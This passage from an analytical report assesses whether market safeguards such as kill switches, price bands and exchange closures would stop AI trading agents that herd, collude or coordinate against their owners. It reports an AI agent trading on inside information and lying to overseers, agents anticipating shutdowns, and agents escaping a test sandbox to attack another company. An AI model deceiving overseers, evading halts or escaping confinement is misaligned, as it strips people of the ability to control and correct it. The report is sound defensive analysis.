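Both hoaxes ended when the false information was corrected. Nasdaq halted Emulex stock only after learning that the news was false, so the pause came from a person's judgment rather than a preset rule. Police work and the courts ended Sarao's trading. In Japan, the attacks fell after brokers cut off the criminals' access, long before the police arrested anyone.

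No automatic pause ended any of the four attacks. Sarao's orders moved prices too little to trigger one, and the false tweet moved the whole market by only 1%. An attacker can profit from small price moves, or do harm without moving prices much, and never trigger a circuit breaker.

Exchanges undid none of the trades either. Sarao's victims, for example, traded within a fraction of a percent of the going price, too close for the cancellation rules to help them. Courts later punished the culprits by taking money from them, but this did little for the people on the other side of the trades.

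### Finding the person behind an order

After the 2010 crash, SEC and CFTC staff spent months assembling records from separate exchanges and firms. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database, the consolidated audit trail. It tracks each order in US-listed shares and options from when a broker receives it, through every change and every venue, until it trades or someone cancels it. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Each customer has a code, so an investigator can add up one customer's orders across all the exchanges.

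The database does not cover futures, so it would not have held Sarao's E-mini orders. Since February 2025 the SEC has let firms leave out individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, so investigators have to get those from the broker. Trades are reported to the database the next day, so it can help investigators catch an attacker but can't help them interrupt an attack.

In the EU, the article of RTS 6 that requires kill switches also requires firms to identify both the program and the person behind each order. The same chapter, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires automated surveillance for manipulation. Alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds, but alerts about manipulation can wait until the start of the next trading day. The longer deadline is reasonable because a single cancelled order is weak evidence of manipulation and a pattern may take a day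 to show, but it means manipulation may go undetected until the next trading day.

Sarao's case shows why the identity of the program matters. One of his brokers kept records of which software had placed each order. These records identified him and showed that more than 99% of the layered fake orders came from one automated program, which he rarely used for anything else. Analysts working for the government found the same technique on about 63% of the nearly 400 trading days they examined. Investigators also had e-mails that helped to prove his intent. In June 2009, he had asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it.

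In the Japanese break-ins, the same kind of audit trail would lead to the victim, because it identifies the account that sent an order. To find out who was using the account, investigators need other evidence, such as login records or the profits on the other side of the trades.

### Why deterrence needs someone to punish

A penalty deters a trader who cares only about money if

probability of being caught × penalty > gain

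Sarao's court order required him to hand over his $12.9 million gain and pay a civil penalty of twice that amount, $38.6 million in all. Under those financial penalties alone, a trader who thinks the chance of being caught is below one in three would expect to profit from spoofing. Prison and a permanent trading ban are further deterrents, but Sarao served only four months in jail and a year of home detention. The judge agreed to a light sentence partly because Sarao had admitted his crimes and helped prosecutors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

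Sarao earned the light sentence by explaining patterns of deceptive trading to the government and helping it build cases against other traders. Prosecutors often break up groups this way, by offering one member a lighter punishment for informing on the rest. The offer works on people who fear prison and do not fully trust one another.

Deterrence failed in the Associated Press case because the suspects were out of reach. It also has little force against governments, such as North Korea, which the FBI blamed for the Bybit theft, because courts cannot jail a state. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect terrorists and hostile states to use AI to cause disorder, but they think the most common malicious users will be employees of financial firms who take care to stay within the law. Threats of prosecution do not restrain those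 employees, even when regulators know who they are.

An AI trading agent is also harder to deter, because it has no savings, career or liberty to lose. The law can punish the firm or customer that runs it, which gives them a strong reason to limit and monitor it. But if the agent hides its conduct from them too, the penalty falls on people who did not know there was anything to stop.

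## AI trading agents that act alike or act together

AI trading agents could crash a market without anyone intending it, because agents that share a model and a news feed may all sell at once. Deterrence would not prevent such a crash, because it works only on people who have decided to do harm. Almost all the evidence that agents could cause such a crash comes from simulations, as does the evidence that learning algorithms can collude without making a deal.

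### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, screened 127 papers and chose 15 that described a trading agent built on a large language model in enough detail to assess. None of the 15 described a halt that works without calling the language model. None described an agent that both records where a news item came from and waits for a second source to confirm it.

If halting a trading agent depends on its model deciding to stop, the halt takes as long as that decision. In TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, several copies of a model act as analysts, researchers and risk managers who debate each trade. Wang and Saxena found that it took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. The steepest part of the fall in May 2010 lasted about three and a half minutes, so an agent that began reconsidering at the start of that period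 would have finished after the price had reached its low.

Seven of the 15 teams had released code. None of the releases enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model, and one, QuantAgent, lacked the risk agent and stop-loss that its paper describes. The releases contained no code for sending orders, so anyone connecting one to a brokerage account would have to write that code and could add limits there. All 15 designs are academic, and commercial products may be better protected. Robinhood's customers, for example, can cap how much their agents trade.

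### From a headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 300 shares and asked it three times in each of 108 situations whether to buy, sell or hold. The situations varied the company, the latest price move and whether the position was already losing money. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

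DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. They sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just dropped 6% and the position was losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

The models also read real hoaxes. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions about the Associated Press tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President" instead. Many of its replies to the original wording mentioned the 2013 hack, so it had probably recognised the hoax from its training data, which it could not do with a new one.

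The second stage put hundreds of agents that follow these measured answers into a simulated market. One stock, worth $100 throughout, trades for an hour. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price therefore stops falling roughly when they buy as fast as everyone else sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated price fell 2.6%. A larger program, designed to imitate the 2010 flash crash, sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. For this program, the formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%.

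Four hundred agents with 300 shares each own 120,000 shares in total, as many as the smaller program, but they sell them within about four minutes of one another because each agent decides once every four minutes. Wang and Saxena assumed that 14 in 15 agents receive the headline. If all of those agents sell, they sell about 470 shares a second, and the formula gives a price fall of nearly $6. The orders arrive unevenly, and each one moves the price more when the market is turbulent, so the price fell by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point.

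Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the fake headline, 100 agents following DeepSeek's answers caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, and 200 agents caused one in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model they followed. Someone who bet on a fall before posting the headline would profit as Mark Jakob did from Emulex, without tampering with any of the agents.

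A broker's usual checks would not stop these sales. Each agent sells $30,000 of shares that its customer owns, at close to the market price, so no single order breaks a limit on price, size or credit. The harm comes from the combined sales of all the customers.

Agents can also deepen a crash that somebody else started. With 400 agents following DeepSeek, the 9.2% fall became 17.3%. DeepSeek tended to sell positions that were losing money, so each wave of sales gave more agents a reason to sell. Of the other two models, Gemini deepened the fall to only 10.8%, and Luna left it at 9.2% because it never sold on price alone. A supervisor would therefore need to know which models agents use as well as how many agents there are.

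### Why the price bands did not start a pause

Wang and Saxena added the American price bands, which pause trading if a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, the bands never triggered a pause.

The band is centred on the average price of the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes. Suppose the price slides evenly from $100 to $94 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $97.60, so the lower edge of a 5% band has moved from $95 to $92.72, and the $94 price is still inside the band. The designers assumed that dangerous falls are sudden, but a crowd of slow agents can cause a gradual one because their selling is spread over the time they take to decide.

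The bands reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6% to 8.2% with DeepSeek's agents, because no trade could take place outside them. In the larger crash, they paused trading twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

Real reference prices, unlike the simulated ones, move only in steps of at least 1%, so real bands would follow a falling price less closely and might catch some of these falls. But Wang and Saxena compare their market to a thinly traded stock, and the wider bands on smaller companies' shares would catch fewer.

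### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents the controls that the published designs lacked:

- A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after a one-minute fall of more than three standard deviations, measured in calm conditions. It does not call the model.
- Hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and stop it from trading at all once it has lost 3%.
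- A second-source check makes the agent ignore a headline that nobody else has confirmed.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents following DeepSeek's answers.

| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price bands only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
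| Second-source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Nearly all of the protection came from the fast halt. Checking the news helped only against false news, because in the other two cases the agents were reacting to prices. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs with 400 agents still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

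The hard limits stopped an agent from trading but did not sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a rule that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds, much as stop orders did in the E-mini in 2010. This strengthens the case against a kill switch that also closes positions. If hundreds of agents hold the same stock, closing their positions automatically could be far worse than doing nothing.

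A drawback of the fast halt was that it froze 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour without any shock, because their own trading moved the price enough to trigger it. Real prices jump more often than simulated ones, so a real version would probably need a looser threshold. With the threshold at five standard deviations, the halt and limits together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

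### How far to trust the simulation

The crash depends heavily on timing. When Wang and Saxena let each agent decide at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them, though 600 agents still caused one in 97%. Splitting sales into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Faster decisions made the larger crash worse, increasing the fall from 9.2% to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute.

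Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. With five times as many value traders and a fifth of the price impact, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood. But all 1,500 would have to own the same stock, and each would need $30,000 of it, which seems a lot for a customer to entrust to an experimental agent. There are no public data on how concentrated these accounts are.

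The simulated value traders buy at a fixed rate regardless of the news. Real buyers might rush in once a company denied the story, as they did after the false tweet in 2013, or withdraw, as trading firms did in 2010. The simulation includes neither response, so its exact percentages should not be treated as forecasts. The comparison between controls is more reliable, and it held across 15 variations of the market and the agents. In every variation, the fast halt and hard limits kept the deepest falls within about one percentage point of their size without agents.

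Public trading contests offer some evidence against herding. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, where the startup Nof1 gave eight leading AI systems $10,000 each per contest to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Given the same instructions, Grok traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, and Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones.

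Those differences appear in ordinary trading but may disappear when something alarming happens. Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini also traded differently on price moves alone, but all three usually sold on news of an investigation. A market with an equal mix of the three crashed in 92% of headline runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400.

### Learning to collude

Herding agents sell too much at once, while colluding traders compete less than they could and share the extra profit, which is less visible.

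Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators receive private information about what an asset is worth. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who pay little attention to such information, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. An algorithm that uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, plays each speculator. It keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation, and after every trade it updates the table:

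new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest profit

The learning rate *a* lies between 0 and 1. A high rate gives more weight to the latest result. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries another at random, but less often as training goes on.

A simplified example shows why speculators would gain by trading less aggressively. Suppose two of them learn that a share is worth 90 cents more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent.

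| What they do | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each trades for its own immediate profit | 30,000 each | 60 cents | $9,000 each |
| Both hold back | 22,500 each | 45 cents | $10,125 each |
| One holds back and the other does not | 22,500 and 33,750 | 56 cents | $7,594 and $11,391 |

Both algorithms earn the most over time if they hold back, but each can make more today by buying extra shares while the other holds back. Members of human cartels usually deal with this temptation by talking to one another and agreeing on how to punish cheats. The algorithms could not communicate, yet they earned more than competing speculators would.

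Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happened. In the first, the price serves as a signal. If noise traders move the price only a little, an unusually large move shows that somebody has traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned that such a move led the others to trade aggressively as well, which reduced everyone's profit. In the example, an algorithm that trades too aggressively gains $1,266 once, then earns $1,125 less in every later round in which both go back to competing. Two such rounds are enough to make the aggressive trade unprofitable.

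Heavy noise trading rules that out, because a large price move might have nothing to do with the other speculators. Collusion then came from a flaw in how the algorithms learned. Suppose an algorithm with a learning rate of 0.1 expects $9,500 from trading aggressively and $9,000 from trading cautiously. It then loses $5,000 on one aggressive trade because noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way. Its estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × $9,500 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $8,050, so it switches to cautious trading. If it now rarely experiments, it may never discover that the loss was bad luck. When all the speculators make this mistake, they all trade cautiously.

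In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither mechanism produced collusion, and the algorithms competed. When they colluded, the market became less liquid and prices contained less information. In the example, the price reflects half of the 90 cents when the speculators hold back and two-thirds when they compete.

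Goldstein also reports unfinished work with the same two colleagues on algorithms that can plan ahead. Without communicating, the algorithms together pushed a price above what good news justified, then sold to traders who were following the trend. A coordinated rise and fall like this could reach a price band if it were fast enough. Ordinary collusion would not, because it makes prices move less than they should.

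### Objections to the collusion results

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the investor and author Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves deny there was any agreement, communication or intent. He is right about ordinary usage, but other traders face worse prices whatever the cause is called. The objection matters more in law. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent before acting, and he suggests they may need a different approach to algorithms. Any new test would have to distinguish learned restraint from ordinary caution, which produces the same small orders.

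A more important question is whether real markets resemble the simulated one. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to the real world better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That answers the worry that participants might behave differently when observed, but it does not show that the simulated market has the right traders, rules and amount of noise. In a real market, a new firm could arrive and trade more aggressively, or staff could notice that their algorithm was passing up profits and retrain it. Retraining is a particular problem for "artificial stupidity", which lasts only as long as nobody corrects the mistake.

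Researchers have little chance of checking this directly because, as Goldstein explains, no available data show which traders use which algorithms. As of July 2025, the paper by Dou and colleagues was still in peer review, and the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it.

The result is probably not limited to Q-learning, however. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites studies in which more complex learning systems and large language models also learned to collude, although some of those studies concern sellers setting prices for goods.

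Collusion would be hard to stop with the controls described so far. A kill switch would work, but the firm that owns the algorithm has little reason to use it while the algorithm is making money. Exchanges could not cancel the trades as clearly erroneous because the prices would look normal. A regulator would have to find the collusion in trading records and order the firms to change their software.

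### A simulated run on a fund

Anand and colleagues tested a situation in which acting alike hurts the agents' own owners. Fifty investors each hold one share of a fund. Twenty must stay, and 30 can choose between taking out $1 now and waiting. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it pays out early, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If *W* investors withdraw, each investor who waits receives on average, in dollars:

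2 × strength × (50 − 1.25 × *W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

Strength is a number up to 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody withdraws, but only 79 cents if the other 29 do, so each investor does best by doing what the others do. Everyone should withdraw below 0.5 and stay above about 0.77, where staying pays more than $1 whatever the others do.

In one version, the fund either doubles investors' money or loses all of it, and the fund's strength is its chance of doubling the money. The average payoff is unchanged, so the theory predicts the same behaviour. But agents trained by Q-learning withdrew far too often, sometimes even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

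The cause resembles "artificial stupidity". If the strength is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth $1.60 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure cuts an agent's estimate of that value by a tenth, so five failures in a row cut it to about 94 cents, less than the certain $1 from leaving. The chance of five failures in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but the agents trained for 500,000 rounds. An agent that has switched to leaving and nearly stopped experimenting has little chance to correct itself, and its withdrawal reduces the payoff for the others. At a strength of 0.8, the agents first learned to stay and later began to leave, sooner if their learning rate was high.

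*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with collusion, in which algorithms reach a "win-win" at other traders' expense. These agents instead reach a "lose-lose" outcome.

The experiment also used 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a large language model that writes out its reasoning. These agents worked out the average payoff correctly and largely ignored the extra risk. But when the fund was of middling strength, some withdrew and others stayed, even though they all had the same instructions. Their written reasoning differed on what the other investors would do. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, their decisions closely matched the theory's prediction.

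Copies of one model therefore do not always act alike. In Wang and Saxena's test, a report of an investigation gave every copy an obvious reason to sell. In the fund, copies disagreed because their instructions gave them no way to choose between two reasonable answers. Herding may be most likely after clear, alarming news, which is also what a hoaxer would write.

Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers and trading halts that work for any kind of AI an investor uses, but did not simulate them. A pause might do less to stop Q-learning agents from leaving a fund than to stop frightened people. People can use a pause to find out whether the fund is sound, but an agent that learned in training to leave would still leave afterwards unless somebody retrained or overruled it. The fund would need people able to judge its investments, and a pause long enough for them to do so.

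The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, launched a broader study called Project Logos on 4 June 2026. The London and Eurosystem centres of its Innovation Hub are running it with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a planned simulated market in which asset managers built on large language models choose portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike over time. The launch notice contains no results, and because the project is about choosing portfolios, it may reveal little about crashes that last minutes.

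### No shared aim against the owners

None of these experiments involved coordinated defection, because the agents had no shared goal of working against the people they worked for. Wang and Saxena's agents sold because each model separately judged that its customer should sell. The colluding speculators made money for their owners at the expense of other traders. The agents in the fund hurt their owners because of a learning error.

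The difference affects what the results show about safeguards. The fast halt and hard limits worked in a simulation where no agent tried to avoid them, split its orders to stay under them, or persuade anyone to remove them. Agents that herd will respond to a limit the same way every time, so engineers can test it in advance and partly trust the result. A test against agents that hide their intentions would be much harder to design, as Christiano's argument implies.

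The collusion research is still relevant to defection because it shows that algorithms can coordinate through prices alone, so blocking messages between trading agents would not guarantee that they act independently. But those algorithms learned to coordinate through trial and error over many rounds, with a profit or loss after each. Systems planning a single act of defection would have no such practice in the market. They would need to have learned to coordinate elsewhere, or to work out what the others would do.

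The agents in the trading experiments also had no way to talk to one another, so the experiments can't show whether they would communicate if they could. Outside finance, studies that Wang and Saxena cite show malicious instructions spreading between AI agents through their messages. Attackers planted those instructions, so the studies don't show agents deciding to coordinate.

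## Judging whether the safeguards would hold against coordinated AI defection

There is no public record of anyone testing a stock market's safeguards against AI systems that deliberately try to defeat them. An assessor can still list what each safeguard needs to work and judge whether a particular opponent would disrupt those things. Six questions cover most of this assessment for any safeguard, from one firm's kill switch to the closing of an exchange.

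### Six questions for an assessor

1. Who holds the switch? The assessor should be able to name a person or body that the system cannot remove or mislead, and that has a reason to use the switch. Navinder Sarao was the only person at his firm who could stop his program. A firm whose algorithms have learned to collude would lose money by stopping them.
2. Does it work without the system it stops? A switch may need screens, a network connection, price data and staff who know what is happening. The Tokyo exchange's emergency command failed in 2020 because it needed a file on the broken device.
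3. What triggers it? The trigger may be a price, a count of orders or somebody's judgment. The assessor should then list the kinds of harm that would not set it off.
4. How much can people stop before they lose the function? If algorithms place 60% of the sides of trades, people could keep at most 40% of the volume going without them. If the switch stops everything, the assessor needs to know how many days investors can wait.
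5. Can people undo the effects? Somebody needs the authority to reverse them, and the assessor should find out how long that authority lasts and who bears the loss.
6. Have people rehearsed it? Useful evidence includes the date of the last live exercise, how long it took and who was missing.

If nobody independent holds the switch, if the switch depends on the system it should stop, or if nothing triggers it, good answers to the other questions will not help. A poor answer on whether the effects can be undone is less serious, because the safeguard still stops the harm from growing.

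Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A shutdown drill can therefore show that staff and equipment work without showing how the agents would respond to a real shutdown.

The table applies the six questions to the main American safeguards, plus the Tokyo closure.

| Question | Firm kill switch | Price bands | Market-wide halt | Trade cancellation | Closure |
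|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The firm; its broker and exchanges can also cut it off | Exchanges | Exchanges | Exchange and FINRA officials | Exchanges and regulators |
| What does it depend on? | Often the firm's own trading systems | Two price processors | One company's index | Accurate trade records | Staff who can disconnect the market |
| What triggers it? | Staff or a preset limit | A price stuck at its band | A 7%, 13% or 20% fall | A price far from the last sale | Human judgment |
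| Does trading continue? | Yes, at other firms | Yes, in other stocks | No | Yes | No |
| Can it undo trades? | No, only cancel orders | No | No | Yes, until settlement | No |
| Have people practised it? | Varies by firm | In regular use | Used four times in March 2020 | Used after several failures | Rarely used; Tokyo's restart was unpractised |

### Three cases

An assessor should ask the questions again for each of three kinds of trouble. In a *shared error*, many AI trading agents make the same mistake and none resists correction. The other two kinds involve coordinated defection. In *quiet coordination*, agents together pursue an aim their owners would reject, but every order stays within the rules. In *open resistance*, agents have gained access to the systems of exchanges or authorities and try to prevent people from stopping them.

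Each cell below gives a judgment, followed by the assumption most likely to fail. The judgments about shared error are based on past accidents and the simulations of AI trading agents, while the others are inferred from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Shared error | Quiet coordination | Open resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm kill switch | Partly holds; assumes trouble at one firm | Fails; assumes the owner can see the harm | Doubtful; assumes agents cannot reach the switch |
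| Price bands | Partly hold; assume dangerous falls are sudden | Fail; assume harm moves prices sharply | Doubtful; assume price data are genuine |
| Market-wide halt | Holds for the largest falls; assumes the error moves the whole index | Fails; assumes harm shows up in the index | Doubtful; assumes the index and exchange software are sound |
| Trade cancellation | Partly holds; assumes bad trades have bad prices | Fails; assumes bad trades have bad prices | Doubtful; assumes the records are accurate |
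| Closure | Holds for days; assumes firms can fix the agents in that time | Fails unless somebody notices; assumes people know there is a reason to close | Best chance; assumes people have sound systems to reopen with |

Every safeguard that relies on prices fails against quiet coordination, because prices can look normal throughout. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls a related problem "adversarial compliance", in which a firm's AI finds ways to take more risk while staying within the law. He adds that the AI may write the reports that supervisors read. He argues from incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

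Limits on how much an agent may own would still help, because they apply whatever the agent's motive. But if 20 firms each let their agents hold up to $50 million of one company's shares, agents acting together could hold $1 billion without breaking any firm's limit. To notice this, someone would have to add up the positions across firms, and the American audit trail receives its reports only the next day.

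Open resistance is less hypothetical than it was a year ago. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. Danielsson says the agents wanted the test's answers, whereas METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

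The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate and enter another company's systems without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence about markets, because these agents were taking a hacking test and, according to Danielsson, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity. It also does not show that trading agents would try to resist their owners.

The main danger in open resistance is that one intrusion could disable several safeguards at once. Price bands and market-wide halts both rely on shared data and on the exchanges' own software, so their failures may be correlated, and having both protects the market much less than it seems to.

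Closing the market is the safeguard most likely to hold, because people can do it with very little working software. Staff at Tokyo's exchange cut the network connection when their screens and emergency command failed. Reopening would be harder if nobody knew which systems the AI agents had altered. Breeden has asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backups, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same measures would also help with reopening, the weakest part of a closure.

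### Stopping twenty firms or one exchange

The loss from a runaway program equals the rate of loss multiplied by the time taken to detect, decide and act. This formula can be used to work out when a single halt is better than many kill switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents at 20 firms go wrong together and each firm's agents cause losses of $1 million a minute. Officials need ten minutes to see that the problem affects many firms and five more to agree on a response.

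They then telephone the firms one by one. Each call takes three minutes and ends with the firm shutting off its agents. The first firm stops after 18 minutes and the twentieth after 75. The total loss is:

$1 million × (18 + 21 + 24 + … + 75) = $930 million

An exchange halt stops all 20 firms at once. The decision is harder because the halt also affects investors who did nothing wrong, so suppose it takes ten minutes instead of five. Carrying out the halt takes one minute. Trading stops after 21 minutes, with losses of $420 million. If the halt costs everyone else $50 million, the total is $470 million.

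| Firms in trouble | Stopped one by one | One exchange halt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $18 million | $71 million |
| 5 | $120 million | $155 million |
| 8 | $228 million | $218 million |
| 20 | $930 million | $470 million |

With these figures, the halt is cheaper once eight firms are in trouble. If all 20 firms could act at once, each would stop after 18 minutes, for an even lower total loss of $360 million. But if each firm's switch works 95% of the time and failures are unrelated, the chance that all 20 work is only about 36%.

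The example so far assumes that stopping one firm leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the remaining agents instead trade more, keeping total losses at $20 million a minute until the last firm stops. Stopping the firms one by one would then cost $1.5 billion. The exchange halt would still cost $470 million, because all the firms would stop at once and no agents could trade more in response. This is a strong reason to prefer one halt to many separate switches when agents may be coordinating, provided somebody recognises the problem in time.

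### Danielsson's case against relying on kill switches

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics doubts that even a market-wide halt would be enough. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), a set of slides for a banking supervision conference, he says that circuit breakers can suspend trading but AI systems "cannot simply be turned off". He argues that financial firms will depend on AI to function, and that shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it running. He adds that the AI systems of many institutions will interact, and may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

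Danielsson expects the dependence to grow gradually, as AI earns trust by doing simple tasks well and firms then give it harder ones. A firm that promises to keep a person in charge of every decision will come under pressure from competitors that don't. He therefore does not find such promises credible when AI brings large savings.

He also argues that AI will be least reliable when the stakes are highest. He estimates that financial crises occur one year in 43, so a model has little data for learning how firms and governments behave in one. If he is right, firms may be most reluctant to turn AI off during a crisis, when they have the most reason to distrust it.

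In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) accept that trading halts have contained the volatility that high-frequency trading caused, but warn that AI systems able to anticipate a halt might get around it. Traditional high-frequency programs usually have a narrow aim in one security or a few related ones, while an AI system could pursue a broader aim across several markets and learn how others respond.

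Their paper includes a model of a run, in which traders decide whether to sell or stay. A crisis occurs if the share who sell exceeds what the system can withstand. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. AI agents make up a share *m* of traders and can always sell in time, whereas people succeed with probability *p*. A run occurs if the system's resilience is below this threshold:

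threshold = (*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *m*) × *p* + *m*]

Suppose *c* is half of *b* and people manage to sell in time 60% of the time. Without AI, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so a market that could withstand sales by 35% of its traders would be safe. If half the traders are AI agents, the threshold rises to 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.40, and the same market suffers a run.

The result also supports having halts. If a pause slowed AI agents enough to give people the same chance of selling, the threshold would return to 0.30. The model contains no halts, so it cannot show whether agents would learn to anticipate them. Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about this is plausible, but they have not tested it.

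They do cite an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model, instructed to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The experiment supports their concern that an agent may hide its conduct from the people who can shut it down, but it did not test whether the agent would resist a shutdown.

### Testing the argument against past closures

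Past closures only partly support Danielsson's claim that AI cannot be turned off. The economy coped when American stock exchanges closed in 2001 and 2012 and when Tokyo's closed in 2020, so the claim is too broad for stock trading, which people can do without for several days.

The argument that AI systems would be too disruptive to turn off is more convincing for other parts of finance than for trading. Danielsson (2026) says bank treasuries, which manage banks' cash, are already among the biggest users of AI in banking. Customers can wait until Monday to sell shares, but they may need to pay wages today. A bank that turned off the software managing its cash would need another way to make those payments within hours.

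Danielsson's worry about dependence is well founded even for shares, because no stock market has yet had to reopen after people lost trust in the software that provides most of the quotes.

His claim that shutdowns may do more harm than good seems truer of partial shutdowns than of complete ones. The separate pauses of August 2015 left market makers unable to price many funds reliably. Share prices barely moved after the 2012 closure, when everything stopped and restarted together. But one calm reopening is weak evidence, and prices fell sharply when trading resumed after the 2001 attacks.

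A complete stock market closure also leaves debts in place. A fund might owe $30 million of collateral on its futures by noon and plan to sell shares to raise it. If the stock exchange closes at ten, the fund has to borrow the money or default, even though it owns shares worth far more. Danielsson (2026) warns that circuit breakers can interact with settlement deadlines and with the procedures clearing houses follow when a member fails. A closure plan therefore needs to specify who will lend to firms that cannot sell.

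Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of a shock, and that surviving a shock in calm conditions can create false confidence. The exchange closures of 2001 and 2012 followed an attack and a storm, when there was no general run on the banks. They therefore don't show what would happen if exchanges closed during a banking crisis, when investors might treat the closure as evidence that firms were insolvent. Danielsson advises authorities to plan for an attack that comes at the worst moment.

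The closures are not evidence of whether AI would anticipate a shutdown, because none of them involved an AI opponent. China's circuit breaker in January 2016 may be a better guide, since traders who expected to be locked in had a reason to sell first. Traders don't need advanced AI to rush to sell before a published threshold is reached. A closure that depends on officials' judgment is harder to predict, though it takes longer to order.

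Danielsson and Uthemann favour predictable rules for a different safeguard, emergency support from central banks. Traders who know that support will arrive have less reason to run, whereas a predictable halt can give them a reason to leave the market before trading stops.

### The case for simple rules and human owners

In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument for expecting people to stay in control. They think the important question is how much power AI systems have, rather than how intelligent they are, and that people and organisations can limit that power even if the systems become much more capable.

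The essay describes many forms of control between trusting an AI's goals and approving its every action. A system can default to a safe state when it fails, stop when it crosses a preset threshold, or have access only to the tools its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Markets already use several of these methods, and the essay cites the circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 flash crash as an example of regulation responding to a new danger.

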